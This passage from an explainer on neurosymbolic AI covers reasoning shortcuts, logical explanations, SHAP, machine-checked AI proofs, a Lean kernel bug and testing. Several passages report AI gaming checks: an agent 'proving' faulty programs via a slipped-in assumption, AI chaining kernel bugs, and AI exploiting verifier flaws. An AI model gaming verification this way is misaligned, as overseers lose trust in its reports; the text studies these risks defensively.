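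- *Language models can call a solver themselves.* A model may skip the call, translate the problem wrongly or ignore the result. Making the check compulsory prevents the first and last of these, but a mistranslated problem can still pass.
- *Real rules are incomplete or conflict.* A checker can enforce the rules that people do know, compute exact penalties for softer ones, and prove when no solution exists.
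- *A language model can do the checking.* A learned judge sometimes accepts wrong answers, so the guarantee becomes a probability again.

They also say that a purely neural system would prove them wrong if it broke the rules in fewer than 1 per cent of unfamiliar cases. That result would weaken their prediction about networks but would not affect the argument about individual answers.

### Reasoning shortcuts

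NeurASP's perfect score applies to the digits as the network read them. More troublingly, a network can consistently give its concepts the wrong meanings and still make every decision correctly. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) call this a *reasoning shortcut* in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, and illustrate it with a driving system that learns the stopping rule from images labelled "stop" or "go".

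Suppose the network reports every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian. The rule requires the car to stop for either, so the car still stops when it should. If an engineer then reuses the network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency but must still stop for people, the ambulance could drive into a pedestrian it has identified as a red light.

| On the road | The network reports | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule, correct decision | Emergency rule, actual decision |
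|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | nothing | go | go | go |
| Red light | pedestrian | stop | go | stop |
| Pedestrian | red light | stop | stop | **go** |
| Both | both | stop | stop | stop |

The ambulance waits at an empty crossing and drives at a pedestrian. Tests under the ordinary rule could not have revealed this fault, because every decision in that rule's column is correct. More training images of the same kind would not have helped either, because the existing images could already have included all four situations.

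### When shortcuts arise

A shortcut is possible when different combinations of concepts lead to the same decision. Let g be the true combination, α(g) the one the network reports, and β the decision that follows from a combination under the rule. The network makes every training decision correctly if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

The network has learned a shortcut if this holds but α changes at least one combination. Under the ordinary driving rule, one combination leads to "go" and three lead to "stop". For each stopping combination, the network can output any of the three, which allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings. One is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts.

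Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, trace the number of shortcuts to the rule, the training data, the training objective and the design of the network. The training data matter, for example, when a network learns to read handwritten digits from their sums alone. If it sees only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, it can read the four as 3, the five as 6, the three as 1 and the two as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes the ambiguity, because the first new sum fixes the five and the others then fix the four, the three and the two.

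For larger tasks, it is hard to determine in advance whether reasoning shortcuts exist. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete. One example shows that a shortcut exists, but nobody knows a fast general method for confirming that there are none. Finding the smallest change to the rules that removes every shortcut is NP-hard.

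### What the remedies achieve

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts in the training images, so that the network is penalised for calling a pedestrian a red light. This takes a lot of labelling, and in the worst case people have to label every combination of concepts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes a method that needs fewer labels, in which a few labelled examples anchor each concept and the network classifies new images by their similarity to these examples. It works if images of the same concept form distinct clusters in the network's internal representations.

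Another remedy is to train on several rules at once. If the driving system learns the ordinary and emergency rules together, with an input showing which apply, "red light only" is the only situation where it should stop under the ordinary rules but go in an emergency. This cuts the 26 shortcuts to three, all of which confuse "pedestrian" with "pedestrian and red light". But it requires first collecting examples of correct decisions in emergencies.

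The overview by Marconato and colleagues records which remedies prevented every shortcut in experiments.

| Remedy | Sums of handwritten digits | Real dashcam images |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts | yes | no |
| Anchor each concept with a few examples | yes | no |
| Infer likely concepts from the correct decision | yes | no |
| Train on several tasks at once | yes | untested |
| Encourage the network to use all concepts evenly | untested | no |

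None of the four remedies tried on real driving images fully worked. A "no" means that some shortcuts survived, though the remedy may have removed many. The successes on digits came on an easier task, because an engineer can cut the picture in two and show the network one digit at a time. Separating the objects in a street scene requires another program to find the pedestrians and traffic lights, and that program makes mistakes too.

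*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) encodes rules and constraints together in a single matrix. Its experiments confirm that design choices about how rules connect to the network also strongly affect how well a system avoids shortcuts.

If shortcuts can't be removed, engineers can try to detect them. The *bears* method trains five to ten networks on the same task and rewards them for recognising concepts differently while still making correct decisions. The networks then disagree about concepts whose meaning the rule leaves open. For example, one may call a pedestrian a red light while another gets it right, but they agree on green lights because the task doesn't allow those to be confused with anything else. People can then label only the concepts on which the networks disagree, which takes far less work than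 labelling everything.

A single network often can't express this doubt. If it gives "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.5 each and treats them as independent, it also gives a probability of 0.25 to neither being present. This makes it less sure that it should stop, so training pushes it towards confidence in one reading, which may be wrong.

### Proofs about misnamed symbols

Some verification tools use a trained network to define the terms in a specification. An engineer who wants to prove that a car stops for pedestrians then writes

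always (pedestrian → stop),

where "pedestrian" is true whenever the network reports one. The ambulance with the swapped concepts satisfies this formula. Each time its network reports a pedestrian, it stops, even in an emergency, and a sound verifier will confirm this for every possible image. The ambulance still drives at people, because its network calls them red lights. The proof is valid for the symbol, but it gives no evidence that the symbol refers to pedestrians.

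LeanGuard largely avoids this problem because it relies on company records, but a car has no records of the people in front of it. To find out what the network's "pedestrian" output corresponds to, someone has to compare its outputs with human-labelled images, including some where a pedestrian appears without a red light. The comparison gives an error rate for images of that kind, and any proof about the car's behaviour towards real pedestrians has to account for that error rate.

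## Logical explanations of what a system decided

When a rule engine refuses a refund, it can report which rule it applied. A neural network or a collection of a hundred decision trees has no such rule to report, but an engineer can use a solver to find which facts determined the decision. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines two kinds of explanation that solvers can find.

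- An *abductive explanation* is a smallest set of input features that forces the decision, whatever values the other features take. It answers the question "why this decision?"
- A *contrastive explanation* is a smallest set of features whose change can reverse the decision while the others stay the same. It answers "why not a different decision?"

"Smallest" here means that the set stops working if any feature leaves it. One decision can therefore have several explanations of different sizes.

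### A loan decision

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if

(income is high and there is no default) or there is a guarantor.

The system approves an applicant with a high income, no default and no guarantor. The only abductive explanation is {income, no default}, and the contrastive explanations are {income} and {no default}. The guarantor feature appears in none of these explanations, so it is *irrelevant* to this decision, although it could determine the decision for another applicant.

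To find the abductive explanation, a program fixes all three features at the applicant's values, then tries to release them one at a time. At each step, it uses a solver to search for an applicant who has the same values for the features still fixed but whom the model refuses.

| Feature released | Still fixed | Does the model refuse anyone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | no default, no guarantor | yes, someone with a low income | fix it again |
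| Default | high income, no guarantor | yes, someone with a default | fix it again |
| Guarantor | high income, no default | no | leave it released |

To find a contrastive explanation, the program works in the opposite direction. It starts with every feature free to vary, then fixes one at a time, as long as the model still refuses somebody with the fixed values.

1. With income fixed at "high", the solver finds a refused applicant who has a default and no guarantor, so income stays fixed.
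2. With "no default" fixed as well, the model approves everyone, so the program releases that feature again.
3. With high income and no guarantor fixed, the solver again finds a refused applicant with a default. Only the default is still free, so the explanation is {no default}.

If the program fixes the default first, it finds {income} instead.

Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one. Otherwise, someone could reverse the decision without changing any of the features that are supposed to guarantee it. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small decision tree in which one decision has the abductive explanations {1, 4} and {3, 4} and the contrastive explanations {4} and {1, 3}. A program that has the full list of one kind can compute the other without consulting the model again.

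People who have been refused will probably care more about contrastive explanations. For an applicant with a low income, no default and no guarantor, either a higher income or a guarantor would reverse the refusal. But the definition doesn't require that the person be able to make the change, so an explanation may also consist of someone's age.

A related weakness of abductive explanations is that they can include extra features because they have to hold for every combination of values, even impossible ones such as a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years of employment. *Hard to Explain* (2024) examines how hard it is to compute explanations that consider only realistic inputs.

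### Which models solvers can explain

The search needs only about one solver call per feature, but each call must cover every value of the released features. For decision trees, Marques-Silva's overview lists methods that find one explanation in polynomial time. Explaining random forests and boosted trees, which combine many trees, is computationally hard in theory but feasible in practice. In 2021, Yacine Izza and Marques-Silva explained forests of 100 trees, each up to eight levels deep, usually within seconds.

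Neural networks are much harder to explain exactly. The first experiments, in 2019, used networks with a single hidden layer of at most 20 units, and Marques-Silva still considers exact explanations of networks impractical, based on results up to 2022. Researchers have since explained larger networks by weakening the requirement. VeriX, which Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett published in 2023, requires the network's answer to hold only under slight changes to the pixels outside the explanation. It can explain small networks that read handwritten digits or traffic signs. An image of 28 by 28 pixels takes 784 robustness checks, and network verifiers often can't finish such checks on larger networks. Exact explanations of a large language model's answers are therefore out of reach.

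### The dispute over SHAP

The best-known alternative gives each feature a score. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. According to *VARSHAP* (2025), it measures how much each feature contributes to the shift in the model's output from a baseline to its current value. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In principle, one adds the features in every possible order, records how much the expected output changes as each is added, and averages the changes for each feature.

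In an example rescaled from one by Létoffé and colleagues, a bank gives its own employees a card limit of £3,000. Other customers get £4,000 if they own a home and nothing if they don't. Being an employee guarantees the £3,000 limit, so for an employee who owns a home, {employee} is the only abductive explanation and home ownership is irrelevant.

If all four combinations are equally common, the average limit is £2,500. It is £3,500 among homeowners and £3,000 among employees.

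| Order | Change due to "employee" | Change due to "owns a home" |
|---|---|---|
| Employee first | +£500 | £0 |
| Home first | −£500 | +£1,000 |
| Average (SHAP score) | **£0** | **+£500** |

The feature that determines the limit scores zero, and the irrelevant one receives all the attribution. In a second example with three features, the only relevant one scores 0 and the other two score 0.08 and −0.5. Létoffé and colleagues construct similar cases for smooth models, in which a small change to the input can change the output only slightly. Marques-Silva and colleagues have made this criticism since *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls using Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed", and Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of studies that relied on SHAP.

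SHAP can be defended on the grounds that it measures something other than logical relevance. The sums in the table are correct. The job raises this customer's limit compared with the average customer and lowers it compared with other homeowners, and the two effects cancel. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) defends the logical definition of relevance, which comes from work on abduction in the 1990s. It adds that a feature this definition rules out would also be irrelevant if explanations had to contain as few features as possible. That supports the definition, but it doesn't prove that every SHAP user wants to know about relevance in this sense. Still, a customer who saw a score of zero next to "employee" would probably conclude that the job made no difference, even though leaving it would raise the limit to £4,000.

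Christoph Molnar gives a more practical defence in Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* A few misleading cases don't show that a method does more harm than good, and nobody has a representative sample of its uses that would settle the question. For a linear model, SHAP scores are about what one would expect, since each is the feature's coefficient times its value, minus the feature's average effect. Molnar concedes that interpretation gets trickier when features interact, as they do in the card limit example, where owning a home affects the limit only for customers who aren't employees.

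Critics outside Marques-Silva's group have found other faults. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argued that Shapley values don't suit what people want from explanations. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives an example in which the model's output is x₁ − x₂² and a person has x₂ = 4. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, x₂ gets a Shapley score of −3. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the score is +12. Raising x₂ would lower this person's result in both cases, because the model is the same, so the sign of the score doesn't show what the person should change. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, lists misleading importance scores among the known limits of Shapley methods.

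Some researchers want to repair the scores rather than abandon them. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) proposes other scores derived from the Shapley value. Létoffé and colleagues keep the averaging but replace the expected output with 1 if a set of features forces the decision and 0 otherwise. "Employee" then scores 1 and "owns a home" scores 0. In the loan example, income and the absence of a default each score ½.

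Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from their tool, nuSHAP, with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure that is 1 when the top features agree completely. The average ranged from 0.84 for decision trees that classify irises to 0.00 for a network that classifies handwritten digits. They conclude that the rankings have essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the irises. For complex models, nuSHAP checks whether a set of features guarantees the decision only on a sample of inputs, so its scores there are not proofs about the model.

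### Arguments people can contest

An applicant may understand the bank's explanation perfectly and still think that the decision rests on a mistake. *Computational argumentation* can represent the objection. In 1995, Phan Minh Dung proposed a framework that consists only of a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. Suppose the bank has to weigh three:

- A: Approve the loan, because income is high and there is no default.
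- B: A credit agency has recorded a default. (This attacks A.)
- C: That record belongs to someone else with the same name. (This attacks B.)

A simple procedure accepts every argument that has no attackers left, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats both steps. Here, it accepts C, rejects B and then accepts A. Logicians call the accepted set, {A, C}, the *grounded extension*. Without C, the procedure would have accepted B and rejected A, so the applicant's objection changes the outcome.

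Suppose B also attacks C, because the record shows the applicant's date of birth. Every argument now has an attacker, so the procedure accepts none of them. Dung also defined *preferred extensions*, which are maximal sets of arguments that don't attack one another and that together counterattack every attacker. Here the preferred extensions are {A, C} and {B}, and somebody at the bank has to choose between them.

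Francesca Toni's group at Imperial College London has applied argumentation to language models. In the method that Gabriel Freedman, Toni and colleagues published in 2024, a language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a score between 0 and 1. A fixed formula then computes the claim's strength. If the claim starts at b, its support is s and the attack on it is a, the strength is

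b + (1 − b)(s − a) if s is greater than a, and b − b(a − s) otherwise.

Suppose the refund agent has to judge the claim "this order qualifies for a refund", which starts with a strength of 0.5. The argument that the customer returned the item in time scores 0.6, and the argument that it was a final sale scores 0.8. The claim's strength becomes 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the agent refuses the refund. If the customer produces a receipt that doesn't mention a final sale, staff can lower the final-sale argument's score to 0.1. The claim's strength then rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the agent approves the refund.

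Freedman and colleagues tested the method on claims drawn from three question-answering benchmarks, one of them medical. It was about as accurate as asking the same language models directly or having them reason step by step. The researchers also proved that raising the score of an argument in a claim's favour can never weaken the claim, which prompting alone can't guarantee. The scores still come from the language model, and the formula doesn't explain why the model gave a score of 0.8. The experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show whether customers or staff would find the mistaken argument.

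### Whether explanations help people

The clearest positive result comes from cloud computing, where *access policies* determine who may read which files. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) presents PolicySummarizer, which describes everything a policy permits. The tool translates the policy into an automaton and extracts an exact pattern for the permitted files. This pattern can be thousands of characters long, so a language model shortens it, and the tool counts how many file names the short and exact versions share. If the overlap is too small, the user gets the exact version. For 497 of 546 Amazon policies, the shortened pattern matched the exact one perfectly on file names of up to 100 characters.

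The researchers recruited 41 graduate students and software engineers and gave them two reviewing tasks. In the first, participants had to find everything an overly permissive policy allowed. In the second, they compared an old and a new policy that looked different but had the same effect, and had to list any access the new one added or removed. Everyone did both tasks first with the raw policy text and then with the tool.

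| Question | Raw text | PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy allows | 61.0% | 100.0% |
| Name a file it exposes outside the intended folder | 70.7% | 85.4% |
| List the access that was added | 43.9% | 95.1% |
| List the access that was removed | 39.0% | 92.7% |

The gain on the second question could be due to chance. The other three gains are too large for that, but participants may also have improved because they were seeing the policies again. To estimate the effect of this practice, Vatsa and colleagues attributed the whole gain on the second question to it. Half of those who had answered that question wrongly got it right the second time. At the same rate, correct answers to the hardest question would have risen from 16 to about 28, but they rose to 38. Practice may affect some questions more than others, but it probably doesn't account for most of the improvement.

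The tool also did most of the analysis for participants. PolicySummarizer computes the difference between two policies directly, and the correct answer to both comparison questions was "nothing". The study is therefore good evidence that people review policies better when a program works out the consequences for them, but it did not test explanations of a learned model's decisions.

Formal notation alone can be of little use as an explanation. In 2023, Ho Chit Siu, Kevin Leahy and Makai Mann asked 62 people whether sets of temporal-logic rules would keep an agent safe and let it win a simple game of capture the flag. On average, participants judged 45 per cent of the rule sets correctly. They tended to approve rule sets whether or not they were adequate, and were about equally confident when right and when wrong. Those who knew formal methods were particularly overconfident.

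Translating formal results into English might help if the translation is accurate. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, trained a small network to describe verifiers' results in words and a second one to reconstruct the results from the descriptions. For 90.0 per cent of 420 results, the reconstruction contained no invented facts, compared with 76.1 per cent for the best pair of general language models. This measures whether a description is faithful, not whether an auditor understands it.

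Research on AI explanations in general has also had mixed results. *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI* (Michel–Delétie and Sarker, 2024) cites studies in which explanations helped novices but not necessarily experts, made joint decisions quicker but less accurate, or led people to rely on AI too much.

Over-reliance of this kind is confidence without justified trust. Trust is justified, or what Elizabeth Black calls "well-placed", only if people rely on a system where it is reliable. In the PolicySummarizer study, average confidence on the comparison task rose from 2.81 to 4.00 out of 5 while accuracy more than doubled, so the extra confidence was largely justified. In the study by Siu and colleagues, by contrast, participants' confidence was almost no guide to whether they were right.

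A study of loan explanations could test whether people's trust is justified by including some wrong decisions and counting how often people accept them. A good explanation should sometimes reduce trust. For example, if a solver proves that an applicant's postcode alone guarantees a refusal, the explanation is correct and gives the applicant good reason to trust the bank's model less.

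## Machine-checked proofs of what AI produces

If an AI's answer comes with a formal proof that a proof assistant can check, people can sometimes rely on the answer without trusting the AI.

Machine-checking works because a proof can be hard to find and still easy to check. Factoring has the same imbalance. Finding the factors of 1,022,117 by trying primes in order takes 169 attempts, but checking the answer 1,009 × 1,013 takes one multiplication, even if the source is untrustworthy.

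A person reading the proof would be a weaker check than a machine. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao points out that bad mathematicians used to be recognizable by their bad writing, whereas AI makes wrong arguments look as convincing as right ones. Tao also warns that AI systems with a goal will cheat to reach it.

### What a kernel does

A proof assistant such as Lean divides the work between two programs. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* explains that the larger one, the *elaborator*, translates what a person or an AI writes, including shortcuts, into a minimal language. The much smaller *kernel* checks only the translation. A mistake in the elaborator can produce a bad proof, but a correct kernel will reject it.

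Lean's kernel checks proofs in the way a compiler checks types, the labels that stop a program from adding a date to a name. Every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a program of that type. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair (a, b), in which a proves A and b proves B. A proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a program that turns any such pair into a proof of "B and A":

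(a, b) ↦ (b, a).

The kernel confirms that b proves B and a proves A, and accepts the proof. If an AI submitted (a, b) ↦ (a, b) instead, the kernel would reject it because the first part of the result proves A where the statement requires B. Neither check depends on what A and B mean.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model, after about six weeks of concentrated work. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, the proof consists of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Nobody could read all of it, and Alpöge admitted that he had not mastered some of the mathematics.

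A day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Four checks supported the decision.

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof file.
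3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several kernels, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported file.

The second and third checks guard against tricks that have little to do with mathematics. Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a user can add a false axiom, skip a step with the command "sorry", or give the name "TheRiemannHypothesis" to some other statement. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that Alpöge's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean is also a general programming language, and cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warned that malicious code in a project could compromise the project's verification. The kernels therefore ran on an inert export. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes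 that this isolated them from any such code.

In Sutherland's tests, the kernel con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds, and another kernel, nanoda, took just under 28 minutes. Human referees have struggled with much shorter proofs. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, twelve referees would only say they were 99 per cent sure it was correct, and Hales worked on a computer-checked version from 2003 to 2014.

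### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Claude has written even longer proofs about ordinary software. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, published a study of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), about ten times the length of the Riemann proof.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by *fuzzing*. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a function that passes the generated input to the library, so it already implies a requirement. Claude made this requirement explicit, roughly as

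for every input that meets the stated conditions, the entry point runs without crashing.

RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude proved such statements for 239 entry points and that the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs.

The work uncovered hundreds of bugs that ordinary testing had missed, some of them for years. They included:

- a counter that could underflow and make a decompression program write outside its permitted memory;
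- a fault in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory;
- a read outside permitted memory that depends on the order of operations on open files;
- a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular program for reading XML files;
- a logic error that lets someone get round a restriction on loading files.

The image decoder is the clearest example of why a proof can find faults that a fuzzer misses. Fuzzers usually keep inputs small so they can try many of them. Claude also repaired the faults it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired programs.

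The proofs cover compiled machine code for RISC-V, a family of processors, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. But most phones and servers use other processors. The proofs don't cover a library compiled for those, so its users still have to trust a compiler.

Anthropic stresses that the verified software can still contain bugs. Each guarantee holds only for the property and inputs stated in its proof, and only under the proof's assumptions. The programs were single-threaded, so the proofs don't cover faults caused by threads interfering with each other. They were also statically linked, with all the library code built in, and the proofs assume a simplified model of Linux. Not crashing is also a weak requirement, since a decompression program could meet it by returning an empty file every time. The study covers a small part of OSS-Fuzz, whereas Anthropic regularly runs a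 different crash test on roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand of the project's repositories.

### Finding bugs with and without the rule

A *logic bug* breaks a rule about what a particular program should do, often without causing a crash. One such rule is that a decoder should return the picture that the encoder received. Programmers often leave these rules unstated.

In December 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of four ways to find logic bugs with Claude Mythos 5. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, the researchers chose 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in the compression programs zstd and Brotli. Claude received the code from before each bug was fixed. A bug counted as found if Claude submitted an input on which the old and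 fixed versions gave different results. Claude had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each.

In code review, Claude read the code and tested its suspicions. For an informal proof, it argued in ordinary language that the code was correct, without a proof assistant to check the argument. The third method, *symbolic execution*, runs a program on symbols instead of particular values and uses a solver to find inputs that reach each branch. The fourth was fuzzing.

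| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found with the violated rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 confirmed by the tool, of 13 that Claude noticed in the code |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

When given the rule, Claude found nearly everything by review or informal proof. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in working out what the code is supposed to do, which is what an explicit specification records. However, the size of the gain probably overstates how much specifications help, because the researchers supplied the one rule they knew the code had broken, which also gave a strong hint about where to look. A team that writes down two hundred rules wouldn't have that hint, because it doesn't know which of them its code breaks.

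Writing the rules down formally can reveal flaws even before any code exists. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how the company, working only from a design document, found a flaw in the design of a blockchain's balance rules while modelling them in Rocq.

The older tools did badly in both conditions. Their zeros in the first are easy to explain, because a tool that recognises only crashes can't detect a wrong picture. But the rule barely helped them, so the lack of a specification can't have been their only problem. The experiment measured how well Claude used these tools on 21 bugs, and a specialist might have done better with them. The study of 123 libraries used symbolic methods differently: a model found the bugs, Rocq checked its arguments, and old fuzz tests supplied the specifications.

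Memory could explain part of Claude's success. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing the code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten disclosed up to 2024, but at most one of the eleven disclosed later. There were nine bugs that no model recalled. Given only the code, Claude Mythos 5.2 found five of these nine and ten of the other twelve, while the much older Sonnet 4.5 found none of the nine. So newer models are better at the task itself, though the totals probably overstate how well they would do on unfamiliar bugs.

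The researchers also found new bugs, some of them in programs that check other programs. Using informal proofs, they found more than 100 in the Linux eBPF verifier, which decides whether a program can safely run inside the operating system's kernel, and several dozen in the Rust compiler's type checks. An AI that can find such bugs could also exploit them to get a bad program accepted.

### The statement and the machine

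Even a flawless checker confirms only the statement it is given. In September 2026, OpenAI published a Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the subject of one of the Millennium Prize problems. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* describes the proof as logically impeccable, although mathematicians were still debating whether it answered the original question.

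For ordinary software, the AI often has to translate the program as well as the requirement, which gives it more ways to prove the wrong thing. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026) tested this with 103 correct and 103 faulty Python programs. An AI agent translated each program into Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and tried to prove it correct. With no restrictions on how it did this, the agent "proved" 98 per cent of each group correct.

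The same paper gives an example of how that can happen with a sound verifier. A program should add 1 to every number in a list and then take the average, but a faulty version adds 1 only once, to the total. For the list [0, 0], the faulty version returns ½ instead of 1. For a list with one number, both versions give the same result, so an agent that slips in the assumption "the list has one element" can give a valid proof of the faulty program.

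Lahiri's remedy splits the work into stages. The agent translates the program without knowing what it will have to prove, and can't change the translation later. To call a program faulty, it has to prove that a particular input breaks the requirement, because it may fail to find a proof even when the program is correct. This version gave a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs, and about 92 per cent of those verdicts were right. A language model that simply judged all 206 was right 72 per cent of the time. Most of the remaining errors came from wrong assumptions about which inputs a program had to handle.

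Every proof about software also assumes a formal description of the programming language or the processor. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, reports how this affected HACL*, a cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers generated about 135,000 lines of code from verified sources and relied on another 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, they twice found errors in the specifications, and users more often found bugs in the unverified C, for example in code that depends on the order in which a processor stores bytes. Fonseca and colleagues found the same pattern in the three distributed systems they studied. Proofs can also miss a program's timing. Cryptographers write code that takes equally long whatever the secret key is, so that nobody can infer the key from the running time, but a compiler may undo this without changing the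 program's results.

### The Lean kernel bug of July 2026

Finally, the kernel itself may be wrong. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that anyone who starts with a positive whole number and repeatedly halves it when it is even, or triples it and adds 1 when it is odd, will eventually reach 1. Lean's official kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, the main independent kernel.

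*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, traces the bug to the official kernel's handling of nested data types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. To process such a type, the kernel generates an auxiliary one. If none of the type's fields mentioned a certain parameter, the auxiliary type omitted it and the kernel never checked it. An invalid value for that parameter led to a proof of "False", from which any statement follows, including that the Collatz conjecture is false. Lean's elaborator would have caught the invalid value, but a program can send definitions straight to the kernel.

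Nanoda made the check that Lean's official kernel lacked, but it had an unrelated bug, which its developers fixed a week before anyone reported Lean's. Kumar's proof passed only the older version of nanoda, which happened to accept the value that the official kernel left unchecked. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False" and reported the fault in Lean, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

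Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* defends using several kernels because two of them are unlikely to share a bug. This is a good argument about accidental errors, but it is weaker against an AI that searches for a way to get a proof accepted, because the AI can combine two different bugs, as in the Collatz proof.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that independent checkers help, and knows of no case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through. Paulson, who created Isabelle, would rather put less into the kernel. Isabelle's developers construct data types and recursive functions from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in the construction can't cause a contradiction. Paulson concedes that this is laborious and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. De Moura's account partly answers the doubt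 about checkers. After the Collatz incident, an OpenAI model specialised in security found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one.

Lean's developers have since added four more kernels, described in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under close human supervision. A compiler bug could still corrupt con-leche, so there is also a Rust translation, con-ron, with a proof that it follows the same checking method.

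This is somewhat circular, since Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. For the Riemann hypothesis, Claude also helped find the proof and wrote one of the kernels that accepted it. This makes acceptance by kernels written by other people, such as nanoda, especially valuable. Size is also becoming a problem. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, another Lean project has more than 50 million, and de Moura says the current way of running external kernels won't scale to such sizes.

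### A checked proof from an unchecked AI

The kernels verified Alpöge's proof, but they did not verify Claude. Claude could still write a false proof, which the kernels would have to reject. If Claude wrote the shop's refund tool and proved that it never pays without an unused confirmation, the shop could rely on the tool. The proof would not cover what the agent tells customers, even if the agent were also Claude.

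Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a program that proves which model generated a reply, so that a provider can't secretly substitute a cheaper one. In tests with Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, checking the proof for a reply of about a thousand tokens took some 17 seconds, but generating replies with proofs took about 72 times as much computing per processor as generating them without. Such a proof doesn't show whether the model behaved well. If the shop's agent falsely promised a refund, the proof could establish which model made the promise, but not that the promise was false.

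## How proof compares with testing and statistics

A shop that can't prove how its agent behaves can still test it. If the agent handles 1,000 test conversations without issuing an unconfirmed refund, the shop has evidence about the real agent, including its language model and payment software, that a proof about a system model can't provide.

A proof covers every case that the system model allows, while a statistical result covers a share of the cases that come from some distribution and has an error probability. For example, the shop might conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.3 per cent of conversations like the tested ones end in an unconfirmed refund. The 0.3 per cent is an upper limit on the agent's failure rate, and the 95 per cent is how often this way of testing gives a correct limit.

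### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the agent breaks the rule with probability p in each conversation, independently of the others. The chance of n conversations without a violation is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

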